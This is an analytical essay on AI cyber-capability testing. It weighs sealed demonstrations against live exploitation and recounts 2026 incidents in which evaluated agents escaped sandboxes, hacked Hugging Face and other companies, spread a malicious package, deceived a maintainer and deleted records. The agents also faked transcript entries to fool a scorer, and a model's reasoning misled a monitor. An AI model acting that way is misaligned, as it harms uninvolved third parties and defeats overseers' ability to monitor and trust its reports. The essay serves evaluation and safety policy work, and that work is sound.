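# Should AI evaluations demonstrate live exploitation or stop at capability indicators?

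## What counts as an indicator and what counts as an attack

An AI model that can find and use flaws in software helps both the people who defend computer networks and those who attack them. Developers, the testing companies they hire, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore measure a model's hacking ability before its release. They can either score the model on skills that attackers need and treat the score as a sign of danger, or let it carry out a working attack on a copy of a system or on one that people are using.

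AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents took unsanctioned and potentially harmful action against real people and organisations. It found no resulting real-world harm. That month, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the same month that its Claude models had broken into three other organisations. A later review by Anthropic added a fourth break-in, from January.

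### Why evaluators measure hacking with the safeguards off

The results influence decisions about release. Frenkel, in *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, describes how Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, scores a model on its attacks and then recommends safeguards against misuse. OpenAI ties its own results to a formal threshold. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them) in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet the threshold, and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and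 release while strengthening the protections around it.

Evaluators usually test an agent, which Siddik (2026) describes in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* as a language model connected to tools, memory and a computing environment so that it can pursue a task over many steps. The software around the model, called a scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results and helps the model recover from errors.

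A good scaffold is one part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists others: better instructions, adjusted settings, extra training on the kind of task being tested, and getting past the safeguards.

Safeguards spoil the measurement because a refusal and a failure look the same in the score. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested several agents on a university network with the university's consent. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code refused the task and finished with no findings. One version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, used the same underlying model and did not refuse. Attackers can get around refusals too. When OpenAI tested its models on its own collection of jailbreaks, which are attempts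 to talk a model out of refusing, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol only 59%. Other filters back up the refusals, but a developer that tested only the guarded model would learn little about what a determined user might get out of it.

"Safeguards off" can mean that a model runs without classifiers, the filters that block prohibited requests in the released product, or that it lacks safety training as well. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July, the models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training. AISI had asked developers for a "helpful only" version of the model, which has neither. Either way, the results describe the model's underlying ability. OpenAI (2026), in its August account of tests by outside partners, cautions that they do not describe how the public product ordinarily behaves. Removing the safeguards also removes a layer of protection,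 so Anthropic considers the practice safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained.

### The range of tests

The least realistic tests are written questions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes question sets on network protocols, cryptography and the behaviour of malware. A model might have to explain what a certain kind of malicious program does when it runs, but the model doesn't attack anything.

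In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model tries to break into a system. In the version that Anthropic describes, the model receives a fictional scenario, learns that a secret called the flag is on another machine in the network, and has to get in and retrieve it by whatever method it can find. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 50 such challenges supplied by Irregular and lists their limits. Each target is standalone, cut off from outside networks, and has no active defenders, and the model succeeds by retrieving a planted flag.

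Capability indicators range roughly from scores on questions or CTF tasks to reproducing a known flaw. These results point to an ability to attack, but the model has not completed an attack on a realistic target. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists reproducing a known flaw separately from exploitation when it compares benchmarks.

An evaluation becomes a sealed demonstration when the attack works and the target is a copy of real software or a simulated network. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the agent receives the source code of a program with a known flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working exploit against a restricted copy. The set has 898 problems, according to Siddik, drawn from ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system. Capturing a flag is not enough to pass, because a second AI model also reads the record of the run and judges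 whether the agent used the intended flaw or found an easier way in. In *CyberBinGym* (2026), a similar benchmark, the victim machine has no connection to any outside network. Both benchmarks use flags, as CTF tasks do, so the target, rather than the use of a flag, distinguishes a demonstration from an indicator.

A sealed test environment can fail to contain a model. OpenAI was running ExploitGym in an isolated environment when its models reached Hugging Face. Even when the environment stays sealed, a test can have consequences outside it, because a flaw found in a copy of real software also exists in the original. During one benchmark run, Astra found two zero-days in widely used browser software, which OpenAI then began reporting to the maintainers.

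Cyber ranges replace the single target program with a simulated network, which the agent must move through from machine to machine. They too are sealed demonstrations if nothing connects them to the outside. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced a range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company network whose security design had passed a review and in which nobody had planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Some of the ranges that Liu and colleagues built also contain decoy machines and defensive software, to test whether an agent can keep going when defences are working against it.

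An evaluator can run the same exercises with internet access. AISI did this in July 2026 so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, but it authorised attacks only on the simulated network. Such a test is hard to classify because the evaluator has not set up live exploitation, since the intended target is a simulation, but the environment is not sealed. If the network controls and monitoring are weak, only the agent's own restraint prevents an attack on a real target.

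Exploitation is live when the target is a system in real use, even if the owner has agreed to the attack, as owners do when they hire penetration testers to break into their networks and find weaknesses. In an authorised live test by Lin and colleagues, ten penetration testers and a group of AI agents searched for ways into a large research university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines. The university's rules prohibited excessively disruptive or destructive actions, and no agent left the agreed scope. A researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them, while a member of the university's IT department watched the network.

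Attacks on people who never agreed to take part are at the far end. The evaluators who disclosed such attacks in 2026 had not planned them; their agents had strayed from the intended targets. In the most serious case that AISI recorded, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. This was attempted live exploitation, as was much of what the agents did on the university network. The university work counts as a study rather than an incident because it had consent and supervision, which the attack on the open-source project lacked.

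### Two senses of "live"

Much of the disagreement over "live" testing comes from different uses of the word. Some writers use it to mean that an attack actually runs against a target that responds. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (2026) describes a "live-target suite" of 20 small, deliberately vulnerable programs run locally. NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* uses "live-fire" for Locked Shields, an exercise with nearly 4,000 participants that simulates attacks on power grids and other infrastructure. Other writers use "live" to mean a system in real use. Lin and colleagues call the university network a "live enterprise environment", and AISI says that its agents acted on the "live internet".

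Someone who says that only live exploitation proves a model dangerous may therefore want only an attack that runs to completion, which can be done on a sealed copy of a system. A critic may take them to mean an attack on a company's working servers, and object to something nobody proposed. Once both have said which sense they mean, the narrower question is whether an attack on a system in real use shows anything that an attack on a good copy would not.

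### Capability, propensity and ruling things out

Capability is what a model is able to do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. A more capable model can be less inclined to attack. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoys that let a model attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra, which is much better at hacking than Sol, never went for them.

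The distinction affects how to interpret the 2026 incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the break-in at a real website during one of its tests revealed nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site lacked common protections and most leading models could easily have exploited it. This is persuasive about capability but harder to accept about behaviour, since Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the site was real and carried on.

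Capability and propensity also need different test conditions. Capability should be tested with strong elicitation and no safeguards, while propensity should be tested on the model as it will be deployed, using a temptation it doesn't believe is staged.

A second asymmetry is that showing a model can do something is easier than ruling it out. One success is enough to show the ability, but a failure may mean that the model lacks it or only that the evaluator did not elicit it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a result as a lower bound on the model's ability, with an unknown gap between the two. To rule out misuse, evaluators would have to be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous work from the model.

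In the university study, GPT-5's results varied widely with the scaffold. Lin and colleagues ran the OpenAI model in five scaffolds. In two of them it found nothing, because one agent refused the task and the other stalled early on. In a third, CyAgent, it finished last of the 15 ranked participants, below every human. In Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, it beat two of the ten professionals, and in ARTEMIS it beat five. An evaluator who had tried only CyAgent would have badly underrated the model, and a CTF benchmark would not have revealed this. On Cybench, a standard set of 40 tasks, GPT-5 scored 45.9% in CyAgent and 48.6% in ARTEMIS, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

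Indicators can help rule out a threat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls strong CTF performance necessary but not sufficient evidence of a real-world threat. If that is right, a model that fails such tasks after serious elicitation probably poses little danger, and an evaluator can conclude this without staging an attack. But this only helps with models that fail. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company had concluded by the end of 2025 that the public benchmarks were "totally saturated", meaning its agents had outgrown them.

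### Three positions

Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* describes a dilemma for evaluators. A test has to resemble a real situation to reveal what a model can do, but a closer resemblance increases the risk that the model will exceed its limits. People who work on the problem disagree about how to resolve it.

One position is that evaluations should test models against live systems with the owner's consent, or at least with a working internet connection. Irregular defended controlled internet access even after the incidents, writing that it is "at times critical for realistic evaluations" because real attackers rely on the internet. Semafor reports that the company has nonetheless cut off access for the models it tests.

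Another approach is to stop at capability indicators, measuring a model's skills and inferring the danger from them without ever building an attack. Few evaluators of hacking follow this strictly. The closest statement of it comes from AISI, which wrote in its early days that directly exploring a capability to cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, and that evaluators might instead use proxies if they check with experts that the proxies are sound.

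The third is to allow working attacks, but only in sealed environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this the default for every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The default requires a hardened sandbox, no internet access, and a check of both before each evaluation begins. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic decides case by case, based on whether anyone could reliably detect and halt a model that went outside its scope.

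## The 2026 tests in which AI agents attacked real systems

Anthropic adopted that default after a series of disclosures in the summer of 2026. Between July 21 and August 6, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta each disclosed or confirmed that an AI agent under evaluation had attacked a system or person outside the test. None of the four organizations had planned live exploitation. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment meant to be sealed. Anthropic's and Meta's agents worked in environments that a contractor had mistakenly left connected to the internet. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

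### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at hard problems and collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it through a package service on its own network, and agents got out of the sandbox through that service.

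According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another on the package service by May, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent doing both. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

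It continued until the agents' activity caused the service to fail late on July 4. After another alert on July 5, responders discovered the takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about. On July 6, OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, which makes the software. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI, although responders had seen it ten days earlier.

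On July 8, agents regained internet access through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same service. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into its production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers, and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters of machines. They also changed one private code repository, but the change never reached a released product.

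OpenAI reported in a July 28 update that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter other people's accounts on four other services, one account on each. The agents used two of these accounts to relay traffic or store data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data, but on July 19 agents gained control of part of its research infrastructure and may have opened some of it to traffic from the internet.

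Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its systems first. It contained the attack and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19, activity on OpenAI's own network set off an alert, and OpenAI began the investigation that led to its agents. On July 20 it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

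OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is an understatement, because the alerts of June 27 and July 5 both came before the break-in and led responders to the right evaluation or service. The monitoring worked well enough to give two warnings, but the staff who received them underestimated the problem.

The benchmark itself also led agents to go outside the test's limits. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the discussion. OpenAI had set some of those budgets far above what its customers can buy, to measure the most that its models could do. This strong elicitation gave the agents more time to look for a way around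 the task.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

While its own inquiry was under way, OpenAI invited in reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. The reviewers published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the reviewers' is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

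The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13 and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these experiments never joined. Those that did were mostly instances of the internal model. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

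The reviewers, Wijk and colleagues, found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's first account, in July, was that the models did so to obtain test solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to produce the flag for any task, but they reasoned that the scorer might read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. The reviewers understand that OpenAI had not implemented this transcript check, which was part of ExploitGym's published design. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully without accessing Hugging Face.

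The agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small trials, and the reviewers saw no case of an agent altering the original source of the transcripts. The deception they found was nearly always aimed at the automatic scorer rather than a human. Faked entries are still awkward for evaluators, who rely on transcripts to work out what an agent did.

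The reviewers acknowledge most of the review's limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates and could redact non-public information. There was so much material that the reviewers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. They also wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

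The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or the extent of the security breach, and almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. It is therefore good evidence about what the agents did during one week and why, but the public has only OpenAI's account of the decision to let the June run continue and of the July 7 restart. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

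### Anthropic's four incidents

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 evaluation runs on July 23 in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three break-ins by the next day. On July 27 it notified Irregular, which had built the tests, and began contacting the victims. When Anthropic published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

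All the tests were capture-the-flag tasks. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, which Anthropic believed. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's first report called this the most serious impact of the three incidents but did not mention deletion. Its later assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

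Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. Claude had not known that this company existed, but the package sent back the company's credentials, and Claude used them to enter a company database.

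An internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that this target was real.

The July search missed a case because Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts recorded a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which attacked third parties after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others, but its preliminary view is that this one was no more severe.

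Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This gives much stronger assurance than the first search, but it may have missed less severe cases, and it relies on Claude to recognise misconduct by related models. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the targets were simulated.

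Anthropic has also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. It has since withdrawn its claims about what the models believed, and now says the models showed recklessness and biased reasoning. METR will investigate all four incidents under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks. The terms are broader than those at OpenAI because METR may examine transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

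### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. It isolated the agents from its own systems and switched off the developers' classifiers. It also left internet access open, so the agents could reach real systems without an escape or a mistake about the network. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised AISI's technical report, notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. AISI said such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

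In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted outside the test's scope. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and July 28. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which was trying to reach the flag through an open-source project. The maintainer suspected the agent's malicious code and refused it. A member of the public was also suspicious and opened the code in their own isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to, according to software developer Simon Willison's (2026) description of a diagram in the technical report.

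Some of the actions had limited real-world effects in contained circumstances, but AISI (2026) confirmed in October that they had caused no harm. The institute admits that in several cases only a person's vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented damage.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but this was three days after the first out-of-scope action. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation, so it relied on general security monitoring to detect the problem. AISI published its report on August 4.

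The difficulty of the task contributed here, as it had at OpenAI. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, which made it seem to the agent, wrongly, that the task was impossible within the permitted scope. But agents also left that scope in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

### How much the AISI counts can support

AISI recorded 17 out-of-scope actions by Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions, both in a single run out of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

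These are small numbers, so the underlying rates are uncertain. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5's rate on these tasks would run from about 11% to 35%, and Sol's from about 0.5% to 15%. The gap between the two models would still be hard to attribute to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives about a 2% chance of a split at least this uneven if both models had the same tendency to stray.

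However, the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals indicate. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts, files and instructions in public that later agents found and used. A single agent's conduct could therefore add to the count in several runs. The misconfigured instructions may also have affected more of Mythos 5's runs than Sol's, in which case some of the gap reflects AISI's error rather than a difference between the models.

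The counts establish that a model can behave this way without being told to, and they make it likely that Mythos 5 was more prone to it than Sol in this exercise. The five other models averaged fewer than nine runs each, which is too few to rule out the same behaviour. A model that behaved this way in one run out of five would still have about a 13% chance of nine clean runs. The counts also don't give a rate for other tasks, or for the same models with their usual safeguards on, as AISI itself says. In later simulated re-runs, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in models from other providers too, which is another reason not to treat the clean runs as a pass.

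### Meta and the other tests run by Irregular

Meta's case is the least documented. The technology news site The Information broke the story, and Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). One of Meta's models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the other company's internal systems, according to a Reuters account carried by The News, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

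eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that Meta has not named the company, identified the systems or disclosed whether the attack exposed any data. Rigsby's *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* reports that Meta promised a full retrospective once its review was complete. The details published so far show that a known fault affected one more victim, but they reveal very little about the model.

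OpenAI disclosed in August that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular evaluation, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real domain and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in tests by Irregular. Willison, who keeps a running list of such incidents, records that Google had known since July and said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google reasoned that the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

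One contractor's tests therefore account for incidents at four developers. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all describe a misconfiguration at that contractor, so counting each developer separately makes the failures look more independent than they were.

### The cases compared

| Case | Was internet access intended? | Who noticed | Time from attack to discovery | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
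| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | No; agents escaped through unknown flaws | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed it within 5 days; OpenAI linked it to its agents after 9 | Hugging Face, which lost private data, code and credentials; holders of four accounts elsewhere |
| Anthropic, three incidents, the earliest in April | No; misconfiguration at Irregular | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | About three months for the earliest | Three organisations, including one that lost records; other systems also ran the harmful package |
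| Anthropic, fourth incident, January | No; misconfiguration at Irregular | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months | Third parties that Anthropic has not named |
| AISI, July | Yes | AISI's security team; the maintainer had separately refused the code | Three days | No resulting harm found; agents targeted maintainers and other people |
| Meta, date not disclosed | No; misconfiguration at Irregular | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | One unnamed company, whose systems the model reportedly altered |

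OpenAI intended to run a sealed demonstration, but its agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws, and did so again after staff had patched the service. This case challenges the claim that sealed environments are the safe option, because OpenAI had made a real attempt at isolation and the model was strong enough to defeat it.

The incidents at Irregular are weaker evidence against sealed testing. The connection was already open, so the models did not have to defeat a barrier. The failure was in assuming that somebody had checked, and Anthropic says that carefully validating the internet paths before each evaluation would have helped reveal the problem. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their sandbox. They used access that the institute had given them, so the case is about open internet access without close supervision and has little bearing on how well a sandbox holds.

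None of the 2026 incidents was an authorised live test like the one on the university network. Critics of live testing can cite them as evidence of how much damage an agent can do when it goes out of bounds, but the incidents do not show that tests with consent and supervision go wrong in the same way.

Detection was slowest where evaluators were most confident that their agents couldn't reach the internet. The earliest break-in during Anthropic's tests, which it thought were offline, went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI knew its agents were online and caught them in three days. This is only a handful of cases, and the organisations differ in many other ways, but the pattern makes sense because a team that believes a test has no internet connection has little reason to monitor outgoing traffic. Anthropic and AISI both say that real-time monitoring would have helped.

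More sophisticated attacks did not cause more harm either. Opus 4.7 used basic methods against a poorly protected company and deleted records. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test planned a much more elaborate deception, but a maintainer stopped it by refusing. Once an agent is outside the test environment, the damage it does seems to depend heavily on whom it reaches, which the evaluator cannot control.

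It is also unclear how many such incidents there have been. Anthropic found its cases after another company's disclosure prompted a search, and it found the fourth only in a second search. Google's became public because a newspaper asked. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed in September that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, another public software registry, in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such events systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and training data. Its work at OpenAI fell short of that standard because the company chose the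 dates and excluded its own response from the review. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review its incident, but the scope had not been settled.

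## The case for testing against live systems

Even after the disclosures, with several investigations still open in August 2026, some security specialists wanted to connect sandboxes to the internet on purpose. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls this a major shift, because for decades technology firms have isolated their sandboxes so that malware or an untested app can't do damage elsewhere.

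Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of testing against live systems. He told Bloomberg that the industry has "an obligation, as a group" to find out what models can do, and that to measure this an evaluator must get them "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". In its account of the incidents, Irregular also argued that attackers rely on the internet and that "threat scenarios lose fidelity" without it. Testing a model before release is meant to predict what criminals could do with it afterwards, and a test without internet access may predict this badly.

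AISI followed similar reasoning until August, giving its agents open internet access to match "what a capable human attacker could do". It says such settings were common practice among evaluators. Other security experts told Bloomberg that simply sealing a model off may make its true capabilities harder to understand. Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security firm Quorum Cyber, argues that companies are already testing models on the internet, intentionally or not, and says "We can't put this genie back in the box." That may be true, but it doesn't justify connecting further tests to the internet.

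### Irregular's stake in the argument

Irregular sells the kind of test it defends. According to ComplexDiscovery, it raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Globes, citing CNBC, lists it among the few organisations able to run advanced cyber tests on AI models. These organisations would benefit if developers came to expect elaborate, realistic tests.

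Irregular also ran the tests behind all four of Anthropic's incidents. In November, EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reported Lahav's explanation that nobody had configured the isolation controls for those tests, and that time pressure played a part. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), co-founder Omer Nevo said the company had lost no clients and that its clients wanted it to lead joint research on how to proceed. The company responsible for the setup error may therefore help write the rules for internet access during tests.

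A commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and AISI, a government body with no tests to sell, held much the same view. But the incidents at Irregular are poor examples of the practice it defends. Irregular had told the models they were offline, and in the test it describes in most detail, the instructions gave them the simulated target's internal addresses. That test didn't need an internet connection, so the accidental connection didn't make it more realistic. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, treats the incidents as a failure of supplier management rather than a sign of what models can do.

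### Real attackers have the internet

A human attacker who gets stuck can download another tool, read the manual for an unfamiliar program or look for published research on a flaw. A model in a sealed sandbox has only what the evaluator put there, so if it fails, it may have lacked a tool rather than the skill. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns more generally that models may perform significantly better in real use than in controlled tests, because the test tasks may be too narrow.

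Underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them, because a developer that believes the underestimate may release the model with too few safeguards. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), models capable of hacking companies could reach the public before anyone knows what they can do.

However, evaluators can put much of what an attacker needs inside the sandbox. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools, and a well-stocked local library would meet most of that need. AISI is now building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, and says it already used them in all its other evaluations. But OpenAI's agents escaped through the internal service they were allowed to use to fetch software. Copying the library into the sandbox before the test and then cutting the connection would close that route, but the evaluator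 would have to guess which tools the model might need.

Open access can also distort the result. In AISI's test, some agents used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left in public, so they didn't all start from the same position. A model might also find a published solution to its task, and its score would then reflect a successful search. According to OpenAI's account of the AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol did not need its two out-of-scope actions to complete the task. Those actions are evidence about the model's behaviour, but they don't show that it needed the internet to display its full ability.

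Neither Irregular's account nor AISI's incident report quantifies how much internet access raises a model's score. An evaluator could estimate this by running the same model on the same range twice, once with a local library and once with a filtered internet connection. If the scores hardly differed, the argument that models need internet access in tests because attackers have it would be much weaker.

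### Real networks have defenders, clutter and people

The Irregular test that led models to a real company was meant to imitate a malicious employee at a medium-sized firm. The model had to survey the firm's systems, reach a database it had no right to see, take the data and avoid detection. To simulate this, a designer has to invent the whole firm, including its neglected machines, its misplaced passwords and the colleague who notices something odd. A real network already contains the details that the designer would not think to include.

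These omissions don't all bias the result in the same direction. Defenders make an attack harder, so a simulation without them overstates what a model could achieve. Clutter, however, can make an attack easier. The Anthropic model that scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one had thousands of chances to find a weak spot, while a model in a simulation with one target would not. A sealed test may therefore understate the danger from a criminal who will attack anyone, and overstate the danger from one who must get into a particular well-defended network.

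Range designers can add some of what is missing, such as decoys and defensive software. People are harder to imitate, and they mattered in AISI's incident, where a suspicious maintainer refused the agent's code. Evaluators could pay people to play the staff of an invented company, but actors who expect an attack may be more alert than employees on an ordinary working day. A live test has an advantage here because it involves real employees. A company can agree to have its own defences and staff tested, but the maintainer in AISI's incident had not agreed to any test.

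A live test would still leave part of the risk unmeasured. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that evaluators must consider whether attackers would adopt a model and how much harm they could do, as well as the model's capabilities. Advocates of live testing can fairly cite this against benchmark scores, but a break-in at one company also measures capability. Evaluators would learn little from it about how many criminals would use the model or what they would attack.

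### A completed attack persuades people

Benchmark scores have become hard to use as warnings. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents built by the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. When every leading model scores near the top, another high score gives a minister or a company board little reason to act.

A break-in is easier to understand than a capability indicator. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that many people called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and that observers saw it as the first real case of AI escaping its operators' control. In response, Anthropic searched its own past tests, and OpenAI said it would monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely, aiming to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes.

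But people can conclude more from a live attack than it proves. The real website in Irregular's test was an easy target for most leading models. A headline about a hacked company sounds much the same whether the target was a bank or a neglected website. A failed attack could also falsely reassure officials if the target happened to have an unusually good security team.

Dramatic demonstrations also attract suspicion. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the 2026 incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects this in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). He thinks OpenAI tried and failed to present its incident as a public-relations success, and that it would make no sense for a company to set its own models up to fail. A developer that had planned to hack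 a real company would find it harder to rebut the accusation of a stunt.

The Hugging Face attack alarmed people largely because nobody had authorised it. A scheduled attack on a consenting client would cause much less alarm, even if the agent showed the same skill. Much of the support for the argument from persuasion therefore comes from events that no advocate of live testing proposes to repeat.

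### Owners can fix the flaws that an attack reveals

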